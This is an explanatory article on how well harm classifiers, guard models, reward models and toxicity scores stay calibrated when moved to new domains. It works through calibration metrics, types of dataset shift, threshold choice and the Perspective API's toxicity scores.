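# Whether reward and harm classifier scores stay calibrated across domains

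## What does it mean for a score to be calibrated?

Many safeguards around AI systems depend on models that assign text a numerical score. A social media platform may hide a comment if its toxicity score exceeds 0.8, a chatbot may refuse a request if a safety classifier estimates the chance of harm at more than one half, and a developer may train a language model towards the answers that another model scores highest. We call all of these scoring models *scorers*. A scorer is calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match the observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the texts that score 0.8 should be harmful.

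The idea of calibration came to machine learning from forecasting. For a while it seemed to need little attention, because the small neural networks of the early 2000s gave fairly reliable probabilities. But later, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that although a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old five-layer one, the deeper network's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

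A domain is a source of text with its own mix of topics, styles and authors, and its own prevalence, meaning the true share of harmful texts. Developers build a scorer on a source domain, and somebody then uses it on a target domain. Because the two domains may differ, a scorer that is calibrated on the first may not be calibrated on the second. Calibration is therefore a property of a scorer and a domain taken together. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calls it "local to a distribution".

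### Four kinds of scorer

A toxicity classifier takes a comment or a short passage and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on online comments that people have marked as toxic or acceptable. Perspective, a public service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a well-known example. The scores from such services are not necessarily probabilities, so *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) excludes them from its measurements.

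A guard model does a similar job for chatbots. It is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to classify a user's prompt, or a chatbot's response to it, as safe or unsafe. Its answer is a word, so the number has to come from one step earlier, from the raw outputs (logits, written *z*) for the two candidate words:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

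This ignores every other word that the model might have produced.

An activation probe scores a text using the activations inside a language model as it processes the text, rather than the words themselves. The probe is often just a logistic regression, with an output between 0 and 1. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, and used cross-validation to choose which layer's activations to use.

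A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number with no fixed range. It is usually trained on human choices between two responses, with a loss that depends only on the difference between their scores, so a single score is not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes the output as an ordinal score, good for ordering responses.

### Ranking, probability, threshold

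People need different things from classifier scores. A team that sorts a queue for human moderators needs only the order to be right. A platform that adds up scores to estimate how much harmful text it carries needs the scores to be probabilities. Operators of an automatic filter need a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, and want the error rates at that threshold to stay where they set them. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinctions for medical models, which they call discrimination, calibration and classification.

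The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

The true positive rate (also called recall) is the share of harmful texts that score above a given threshold. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of harmless texts that do. Precision is the share of texts above the threshold that are harmful. It depends on both rates and on prevalence, so it can drop just because a smaller share of a platform's texts is harmful.

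Calibration has a standard picture, the reliability diagram. One sorts the texts into bins by score and plots, for each bin, the share of harmful texts against the mean score. A calibrated scorer puts the points on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores overstate harm. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

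Here *N* is the number of texts, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, *ȳ_b* the share of those that are harmful and *s̄_b* their mean score. ECE uses the absolute difference between *ȳ_b* and *s̄_b*, so ECE alone does not show whether the scores are too high or too low.

Many published figures use a different version of ECE, which can miss errors in harm scores. Guo and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, compare accuracy with confidence in the class the model predicts. A text with a harm score of 0.1 then counts as a "harmless" prediction with confidence 0.9, and it shares a bin with the texts that score 0.9. If 100 texts score 0.1 and 20 of them are harmful, and another 100 score 0.9 and all are harmful, the scores understate the rate of harm by 0.1 in both groups. This version of ECE is still zero, because mean confidence and accuracy across the shared bin are both 0.9.

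The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score *s* and the label *y*, where *y* is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the true probability has the lowest expected penalty. If an email has a 70% chance of being spam, Roitman calculates, a score of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while scores of 0.9 and 0.5 both have an expected penalty of 0.25. The drawback is that the Brier score combines calibration with how far the scores separate texts with different harm rates. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the standard decomposition as calibration error, minus a term for this separation, plus a term that depends only on the data. A better Brier score may therefore reflect better separation without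 better calibration.

### Ten texts, scored twice

Take ten texts, five of them harmful, and a second set of scores that are the squares of the original ones.

| Text | Label | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| B | harmful | 0.90 | 0.8100 |
| C | harmful | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| D | harmful | 0.70 | 0.4900 |
| E | harmless | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| F | harmful | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
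| G | harmless | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| H | harmless | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| I | harmless | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| J | harmless | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

There are 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text has the higher score in every pair except F and E, so AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. Squaring the scores preserves their order, so the AUROC doesn't change. With two bins, split at 0.5, the original scores are perfectly calibrated. The upper five average 0.80 and four of them are harmful, while the lower five average 0.20 and one is harmful. The squared scores are too low in both bins.

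| | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ECE, two bins | 0 | 0.143 |
| Brier score | 0.097 | 0.123 |
| True positive rate at 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate at 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Precision at 0.5 | 80% | 100% |

With the scores squared, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 now lets text D through and no longer raises a false alarm on E. Whether that is worse depends on what the operator cares about, but the filter's decisions have changed even though its threshold has not. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, the square of 0.5, restores exactly the old decisions, but the squared scores are still miscalibrated.

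The ECE of zero in the table depends partly on the use of two bins. With ten bins of equal width, the original scores have an ECE of 0.24, because six of the ten texts are alone in their bins, where the observed rate of harm can only be 0 or 1. Ten texts are an extreme case, but the problem also affects larger samples. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that ECE tends to be too high and depends on the number of bins. Small differences between published values are therefore hard to interpret.

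### How each property can hold without the others

A good AUROC is no evidence of calibration. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as squaring, leaves the AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of every pair of texts. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a cancer model whose probabilities are all divided by 100. Its AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

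A scorer can also be calibrated without ranking texts well. If half of the texts are harmful, a scorer that gives 0.5 to every text is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A calibrated scorer can still have different error rates in different domains. Suppose that a scorer is perfectly calibrated on two forums. On a clear-cut forum it gives 0.1 to half of the texts and 0.9 to the rest, while on a murkier forum it gives 0.4 and 0.6. Half of the texts are harmful on either forum, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the false positive rate is 10% on the clear-cut forum and 40% on the murky one, where more harmless texts are borderline. False positive rates shift by comparable amounts with real classifiers. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports results for classifiers of images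 and text, with thresholds set on recalibrated scores to give a 5% false positive rate. (Recalibration means fitting a new map from scores to probabilities, or choosing a new threshold, without retraining the scorer.) Two versions of the score gave rates of 5.1% and 6.0% on fresh data from the same benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on another benchmark. The recalibration used only the original benchmark, so the scores may also have lost their calibration on the new one.

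A threshold can also work on scores that are not probabilities. Tehabsim and colleagues choose a false alarm budget, say 1%, and place the threshold at the score that only 1% of a set of harmless prompts exceed. The false alarm rate carries over to a new domain only if the upper tail of the harmless scores stays the same, and there is no reason to expect that it will. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) points out that a threshold from one pool of texts need not sit at the same quantile of another pool's harmless scores. AUROC is of little help at such strict settings because it averages over all false positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks of one type at a 1% budget.

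In practice, a classifier can make good decisions while its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on prompts that users had disguised to get around a chatbot's safety training. It reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the test prompts for a score built on a model's internal attention. The score's AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.858, while its ECE more than quadrupled, from 0.045 to 0.203.

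Recalibration can make decisions worse if the threshold doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that grade answers, using a fixed rule that accepts an answer when the grader's confidence is at least 0.5. They fitted a recalibration map on the other domains and applied it to the domain in use. The map lowered many scores below 0.5, which cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from 0.507 to 0.728.

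### What ECE hides

Suppose that 90% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are harmful on one forum and 50% on another. If equal numbers of these texts are pooled from each forum, 70% of them are harmful, which matches the score. That bin then adds nothing to the pooled expected calibration error (ECE), even though the score is off by 0.2 on each forum.

Pooling can hide miscalibration in real models. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model that picks from a list of options. Its ECE over all 1,065 items was 0.073, which looks acceptable. When ECE was computed separately for each question type and then averaged, it was 0.143, because the model was underconfident by 0.05 on short lists and overconfident by 0.22 on the longest. Some of the increase is probably noise, since ECE runs high in small groups and the average weights all groups equally. But errors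 in opposite directions also cancel out when the items are pooled. Likewise, *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), which audits a model that predicts whether AI agents will complete their tasks, reports pooled gaps of 0.017 and 0.042 but gaps of 0.105 to 0.142 in three individual cells.

In these cases the analyst knew which groups to compare, but often nobody does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched without group labels for regions of inputs where models were over- or underconfident, using twelve language models and four benchmarks. They found such regions in many combinations of model and benchmark, though some models were miscalibrated by about the same amount everywhere. The grouping diagram that Lane describes is a check that takes less work. It splits each bin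 of a reliability diagram into two groups of inputs whose accuracies are as far apart as possible.

ECE also doesn't show where in the score range the error sits. In a set of 1,000 comments, 950 might be plainly harmless, with scores near zero that are off by 0.01, while the other 50 lie close to the threshold and are off by 0.30. The ECE is then 0.0245, an excellent figure, even though nearly every decision in doubt falls among those 50 comments. A reliability diagram would show the large gap, but as Guo and colleagues observe, it does not show how many texts each bin holds, so it needs a histogram beside it.

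The way a new domain differs from the old one determines how badly a score goes wrong and which of its uses suffer. Under label shift, the share of harmful texts changes, but harmful and harmless texts each look as they did before. Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes, but the right label for any given text stays the same. Under concept shift, the right label for the same text changes because the definition of harm, the context or the audience is different.

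## Why can a calibrated score go wrong on new text?

Let *x* be a text, *y* its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and *s* the score that a scorer gives it. Write *P* for probabilities in the source domain and *Q* for probabilities in the target domain. A scorer is calibrated on the source if, for every score that occurs there,

$$P(y=1 \mid s) = s$$

This equation puts no condition on *Q*. Whether *Q*(*y*=1 | *s*) also equals *s* depends on what has changed between the two domains, and there are two ways to take a domain apart:

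$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Label shift changes *P*(*y*), the prevalence, but not *P*(*x* | *y*). Covariate shift changes *P*(*x*), the mix of texts, but not *P*(*y* | *x*). Concept shift changes *P*(*y* | *x*) itself. These categories follow the taxonomy in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) reports that the taxonomy's term for label shift is "prior probability shift" and that it also has a residual class for changes that fit none of the three. A move from one forum to another probably belongs in this residual class more often than not, since new topics, new users and new moderators tend to arrive together. The pure cases are still useful to study because each harms calibration differently.

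### Label shift

Label shift assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless texts change:

$$Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y), \qquad Q(y) \neq P(y)$$

The standard example is a pneumonia classifier. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that learned to recognise pneumonia from X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it, and that a clinic still uses during an outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but a doubtful image is now much more likely to show it.

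The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule. A score depends on the label only through the text, so if harmful texts look the same in both domains, their scores have the same distribution too, and likewise for harmless texts. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) state this in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* for any function of the input, including a randomised one. Let π_P and π_Q be the prevalence in the source and in the target. In the source, the odds that a text with score *s* is harmful are

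$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid s)}{P(y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi_P}{1-\pi_P}$$

The target odds have the same form, with the same first factor and with π_Q in place of π_P. Dividing one equation by the other removes the shared factor and leaves the correction:

$$\text{target odds} = \text{source odds} \times \frac{\pi_Q/(1-\pi_Q)}{\pi_P/(1-\pi_P)}$$

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and explained that it needs only the ratio of how common a given score is among harmful texts to how common it is among harmless ones. A calibrated source score already contains that ratio.

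Suppose a scorer is calibrated on a source where half of the texts are harmful, then used on a target where 2% are. In the source, a score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. The prior odds are 1 to 1 in the source but 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, in the target. The same score therefore means odds of 9 to 49 in the target, which is a 9/58 (about 0.155) probability of harm.

| Score, calibrated at 50% prevalence | True probability at 2% prevalence |
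|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.669 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 |

Balanced training sets are common, and harmful text is rare in most places where people use a scorer, so the main concern is scores that are too high. Scores can also be too low. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 5%, the odds of having it grow by a factor of about 53, and a patient with a calibrated score of 0.10 in the old population has a probability of about 0.85 in the new one.

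The correction works only on a score that was calibrated to begin with. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, simulated a drop in prevalence from 50% to 10% with a scorer that was underconfident in the source. Applying the prior-odds correction directly to its raw scores left a mean squared calibration error of 0.026. That was worse than recalibrating on source data and ignoring the shift altogether, which left 0.016. When they recalibrated on the source and then corrected for the new prevalence, the error fell to 0.00019. (The operator also needs to know the new prevalence, which under label shift one can estimate from unlabelled text.)

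A fixed threshold fares better than the probabilities do. Since the scores of harmful texts keep their distribution, the share of them above any threshold stays the same, and so does the share of harmless texts above it. The true positive rate and the false positive rate therefore do not move. Nor does AUROC, which depends on the same two distributions. Precision does move, because it is a ratio of counts:

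$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a filter has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Among 10,000 texts at 50% prevalence, it catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful texts and raises 250 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.95. At 2% prevalence, it catches 180 of 200 harmful texts and raises 490 false alarms, and precision falls to about 0.27. Moderators reviewing the flagged texts would now find most of them harmless, even though the filter's true and false positive rates have not changed. Counting flags would also overstate the amount of harm in this domain, because the filter flags 6.7% of texts when only 2% are harmful. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes this bias of "classify and count".

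Because pure label shift leaves the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold unchanged, it can be tested for. If the false positive rate differs between the domains by more than sampling error, the shift is not pure label shift. Either the harmless texts or the definition of harmless must have changed. The test is easy to run when harmless text is plentiful. With 500 harmless texts and a rate of 5%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a measured rate of 12% is clearly more than sampling error. An unchanged rate at one threshold is consistent with label shift but doesn't prove it, since the harmful texts may have changed, or the harmless ones may score differently without changing the share above that threshold.

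The classifiers of images and text whose false positive rate rose sharply on a second benchmark fail this test, so correcting for prevalence alone could not have fixed their scores.

Lipton and colleagues, drawing on work on causality, note that label shift suits problems in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift suits those in which the features cause the label. Harmful text can fit either description. A spammer decides to send spam before writing the message, so a busier week for spammers plausibly means more spam of the same kind, which is label shift. Toxicity looks more like covariate shift, since a reader judges words that somebody has already written.

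### Covariate shift

Covariate shift leaves the label of each text alone, or its probability where readers disagree:

$$Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x), \qquad Q(x) \neq P(x)$$

A scorer can lose calibration on new text even if no label has changed, because it gives the same score to many different texts, and calibration only requires that the score match their average label.

Suppose that a score of 0.7 covers two kinds of comment in equal parts. One is friendly swearing, of which 40% is toxic, and the other is insults, all of which are toxic. The average is 70%, so the score is calibrated. Now use the scorer on a gaming forum where friends swear at each other all day, and where 90% of the comments with this score are friendly swearing and 10% are insults. The true rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%. On a forum with the opposite mix it would be 94%. In general, the rate of harm at a given score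 is a weighted average over the kinds of text that receive it,

$$Q(y=1 \mid s) = \sum_{g} Q(g \mid s)\,P(y=1 \mid g, s)$$

where *g* runs over the kinds of text and the weights belong to the target domain. Recalibration on the source can't help, because the score was already right there. A new map fitted on the gaming forum would send 0.7 to 0.46, and would then be wrong on the old forum. No map from scores to probabilities serves both, since the map receives 0.7 in either case and has no way of telling swearing from insults.

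Mixtures like this occur in real models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests models that judge whether a passage contains invented facts and return a confidence with each verdict. For every model tested, the slope in a regression of correctness on confidence differed significantly between types of invention, so the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy for different types. If the mix of types changes, the accuracy at that confidence changes too. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer fixed questions about a text, reports miscalibration on almost every combination of model and question. The same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another.

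Calibration would survive every covariate shift if the score equalled the true probability for each text, *s*(*x*) = *P*(*y*=1 | *x*), and not just on average. Every text with a score of 0.7 would then have a 70% chance of being harmful, so the mix of those texts would not matter. Tasche proves more generally that when an input is replaced by a summary of it, such as a score, the covariate shift assumption carries over to the summary only if the summary is "sufficient", meaning that it keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. (The theorem assumes that the target contains only kinds of input that could also occur in the source.) The label shift assumption, by contrast, carries over to any summary.

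No trained scorer meets the condition exactly. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that falls short of the optimal one, and the shortfall is likely to be largest where it does the most harm. Tasche, drawing on earlier work, notes that a model learns probabilities least well for inputs that were rare in its training data, and the target domain may consist largely of those inputs. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) illustrates the problem with synthetic data, where the true probabilities are known. It fits a small neural network to a finite source sample, recalibrates it with source labels, and compares the result with the true probabilities in both domains. The recalibration map that works for the source differs from the one needed for the target.

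Under covariate shift, a fixed threshold loses the protection it has under label shift. Putting numbers to an example of Tasche's shows how much. Each item has a single feature. In the source, 30% of items are positive, and the feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1.5 for positives and 0 for negatives. In the target, the feature centres on 2.5, but the probability of being positive at each value of the feature stays the same. A filter flags every item whose true probability of being positive is at least 0.5.

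| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 57% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 52% |
| Precision | 72% | 85% |

The filter uses the true probability of every item, which no real scorer can do. Its false alarm rate still rises to more than half, because the target negatives resemble positives more than the source negatives did. Precision also improves, so an operator who watched only precision would think the filter was doing better.

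Covariate shift usually changes prevalence as well, so it is easy to mistake for label shift, and specialists disagree about particular cases. One calibration method is designed for classifiers that go from balanced classes to very unequal ones. Its inventors call this setting covariate shift, but Moreo objects that only the class shares have changed. The distinction determines whether scores need a prior-odds correction. Suppose that prevalence falls from 50% to 2% and a text scores 0.9. Under label shift, its true probability is 0.155. Under covariate shift, with a scorer that gives true probabilities, it is still 0.9, and the correction would make the score wrong. Garg and colleagues point out that different assumptions can fit the same observations and call for different remedies, so an operator cannot choose a remedy from a drop in prevalence alone.

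### Concept shift

Both cases so far leave some part of the relation between texts and labels intact. Concept shift removes that support:

$$Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$$

Label shift also changes this probability, but by a known formula. Concept shift means a change in what counts as harmful. For example, a policy that bans only credible threats would leave up the sentence "Somebody should punch that referee," while a policy that bans any call for violence would remove it. Similarly, a slur that members of a group use among themselves may be unremarkable in their own forum and abusive in another. A scorer that reads only the words must give the same score in both settings.

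That score can't be correct under both policies. Suppose that 10% of sentences like the one about the referee count as harmful under the first policy and 80% under the second. A score of 0.1 or 0.8 is correct under one policy and off by 0.7 under the other. The best compromise, 0.45, is off by 0.35 under both. More training data and a larger model would not narrow the gap, because the policies themselves differ. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, since the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

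Some concept shifts are milder than that. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* gives the example of a change in the cut-off on a continuous scale. If a platform rates comments by severity from 0 to 10 and raises the cut-off for removal from 5 to 7, comments between the two values change from harmful to harmless, but the order of severity doesn't change. A scorer that ranks by severity may need only a higher threshold. The slur is a worse case because one community would place such comments near the top of the scale and the other near the bottom, so the ranking itself is wrong and no threshold can fix it.

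Pure concept shift is also invisible to anyone who monitors only the scores. If the texts don't change, neither do their scores or the share above the threshold. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 comments, and 900 of the flagged comments break the rules. The platform then relaxes its policy so that 200 of those 900 become acceptable. The filter still flags 1,000 comments, but its precision has fallen from 90% to 70%. The only way to find this out is to have people label some of the flagged comments under the new policy.

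One remedy is to give the scorer the policy or community as context along with the text. If the probability of harm depends on the text and this context together, the scorer can in principle give the right probability everywhere, and a move to another community becomes a change in the mix of inputs. Tasche's analysis shows that dropping a component of the input can destroy a covariate shift relation that held for the full input. Much of what looks like concept shift in text may therefore be covariate shift in text plus context, scored by a model that receives only the text. Adding context helps only for policies and communities of which the scorer has seen enough examples, or whose rules it can apply from a description.

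### Which thresholds should stay fixed?

Some thresholds ought to survive a change of domain. Suppose that a false alarm costs *c*_FP, that a missed harmful text costs *c*_FN, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If a text is harmful with probability *p*, the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − *p*)*c*_FP and the expected cost of leaving it up is *p* *c*_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

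$$p \;\geq\; \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

This is a special case of a rule in Elkan's paper that also allows for losses from correct decisions. If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

The formula doesn't include prevalence or the mix of texts. Both affect the decision through *p*, so a threshold on the true probability should stay the same under label shift and covariate shift. It should also stay the same under concept shift, provided that *p* is the probability of harm by the new definition. If the two errors are equally bad, the filter in the table above, with its threshold of 0.5, still makes the best possible decisions in the target, even though it now flags more than half of the negatives. The threshold should move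 when one error becomes worse relative to the other. A forum for children and a forum for trauma surgeons might reasonably use different thresholds on the same probability.

A threshold on a raw score, by contrast, can become wrong when prevalence changes. Suppose a scorer calibrated at 50% prevalence is used at 2% with its threshold still at 0.5. A text that only just reaches the threshold has a true probability of 0.02, so the filter behaves as if a missed harmful text were 49 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who considers the two errors equally bad would have to raise the threshold on the raw score to 0.98. Elkan notes a related problem with naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding their threshold empirically instead of taking it from the cost formula.

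Many operators choose a threshold to meet a target, such as a 1% false alarm rate or 90% precision. When the text changes, the same threshold usually stops meeting its target, but which changes are safe depends on the target. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate keeps that rate under pure label shift, even if the scores are not probabilities, but can miss it under covariate shift, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated probabilities. A threshold set for 90% precision misses its target even under pure label shift.

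### Testing calibration under shift

For some years, researchers usually judged a calibration method by its performance on fresh data from the same source. Temperature scaling, a simple method, did very well on this test. It divides a model's raw outputs by a constant *T*, chosen on held-out labelled data, before turning them into probabilities. A value above 1 pulls the probabilities away from the extremes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how this method and several alternatives perform when the data change in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

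The researchers trained models on standard datasets and then degraded the test data step by step. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The objects in the pictures stayed the same, so this is a case of covariate shift. They also used online advertising data, where a model predicts whether a user will click, and replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. They compared temperature scaling with methods including the unmodified network, dropout (which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off), and ensembles (which average ten networks trained from different random starting points).

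Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on the original images and under mild distortion, but its ECE rose sharply under stronger distortion, where ensembles and dropout tended to do better. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. This result is the most relevant to harm scorers, since clicking is a yes-or-no outcome and only about a quarter of the examples were positive. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them, so size alone does not explain their advantage.

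In their text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small language model to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups, then tested it on messages from ten others. None of the available answers was correct for the new messages, so they could measure only whether the model became less certain. With temperature scaling, its certainty hardly fell. The study is therefore strong evidence that good calibration on the source data doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere, but it gives no estimate of how large the error would be for a toxicity classifier on a new platform.

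Later work on language models has mostly found the same pattern, often with overconfidence. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests a detector of machine-written text on ten domains, leaving each one out of the training data when testing on it. The detector performed much worse than usual, yet 99.4% of its probabilities were within 0.05 of 0 or 1. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also identifies overconfidence as the main failure of the language models it tests on unfamiliar data. But one commercial model in *TypedBench* was underconfident at every confidence level on a question about the priority of support tickets.

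A recalibration map fitted on clean text can correct only part of the calibration error on altered text. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* altered the test texts in six ways, including typing errors and truncation, and applied a map fitted on the clean versions. Putting the text in all capitals lowered one model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced the ECE to 0.169, while a map fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116, so the old map achieved 63% of the possible improvement. A fine-tuned model had a much better ECE on clean text, 0.056, but capitals caused a larger increase, to 0.202. The old map reduced this only to 0.160, compared with 0.091 for a new map, which was 38% of the possible improvement.

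Good performance on the source data can even lead people to choose a worse method for new text. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from how much a model's repeated answers agree, and tests the estimates across languages and subjects. When the languages changed, its main method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. A variant that did well on the original data did worse than the main method under every category of shift. On new kinds of mathematics, it also did worse than the token probabilities it was meant to improve.

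Some results are more encouraging. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. The models had a lower ECE and Brier score than the competing methods on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and trivia questions (TriviaQA), although *CALIBER* treats a third set, SimpleQA, as a more extreme shift that needs separate interpretation. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models with more pretraining data tend to be better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. It also notes that experiments in the earlier literature, including those by Ovadia and colleagues, change the inputs but not the distribution of human labels. They therefore provide little evidence about concept shift, which may be the most important kind of shift for judgements of harm.

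## Do toxicity scores mean the same thing on every platform and in every year?

Jigsaw's Perspective API has been the standard tool for measuring toxicity since 2017, and its history shows what happens to a score when the texts, the users and the scorer all change. A website sends the service text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how the website can then warn the commenter, sort a queue for human moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day.

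Researchers also came to depend on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 test it as a classifier, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 use it to measure online discussion, 29 use it to filter training data and 18 critique it. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

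Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive others out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling scheme for the training comments required only one of the two. The scorer therefore learned a broader concept than the definition given to users.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a test of how readily language models produce toxic text, describes the toxicity scorer of that time as a neural network that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The scorer had an AUROC of 0.97. Later versions covered 18 languages.

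### A probability, but for which texts?

Gehman and colleagues wrote that Jigsaw's toxicity score could be interpreted as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw scores to observed frequencies. They labelled every prompt that scored above 0.5 as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues disagree, arguing that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters, because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset with equal amounts of toxic and non-toxic text.

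A score fitted on an even split of toxic and non-toxic texts may be an accurate probability for texts from that split, but hardly any platform has that much toxic text. In one large collection of news comments, described below, raters called 7.6% toxic. If the toxic and non-toxic comments there each looked like those in Jigsaw's dataset, the prior-odds correction for label shift would turn a score of 0.5 into a probability of 0.076, and a score of 0.9 into 0.43. A comment would have to score above 0.92 to be more likely toxic than not.

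Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human judgements of tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK general election. From 8.93 million tweets they drew 1,000, with 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores, and had five people label each one. If the scores had been probabilities, about 500 of the 1,000 tweets would have been toxic, but the five annotators each labelled between 12 and 103 as toxic. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only a 0.2 probability of being toxic.

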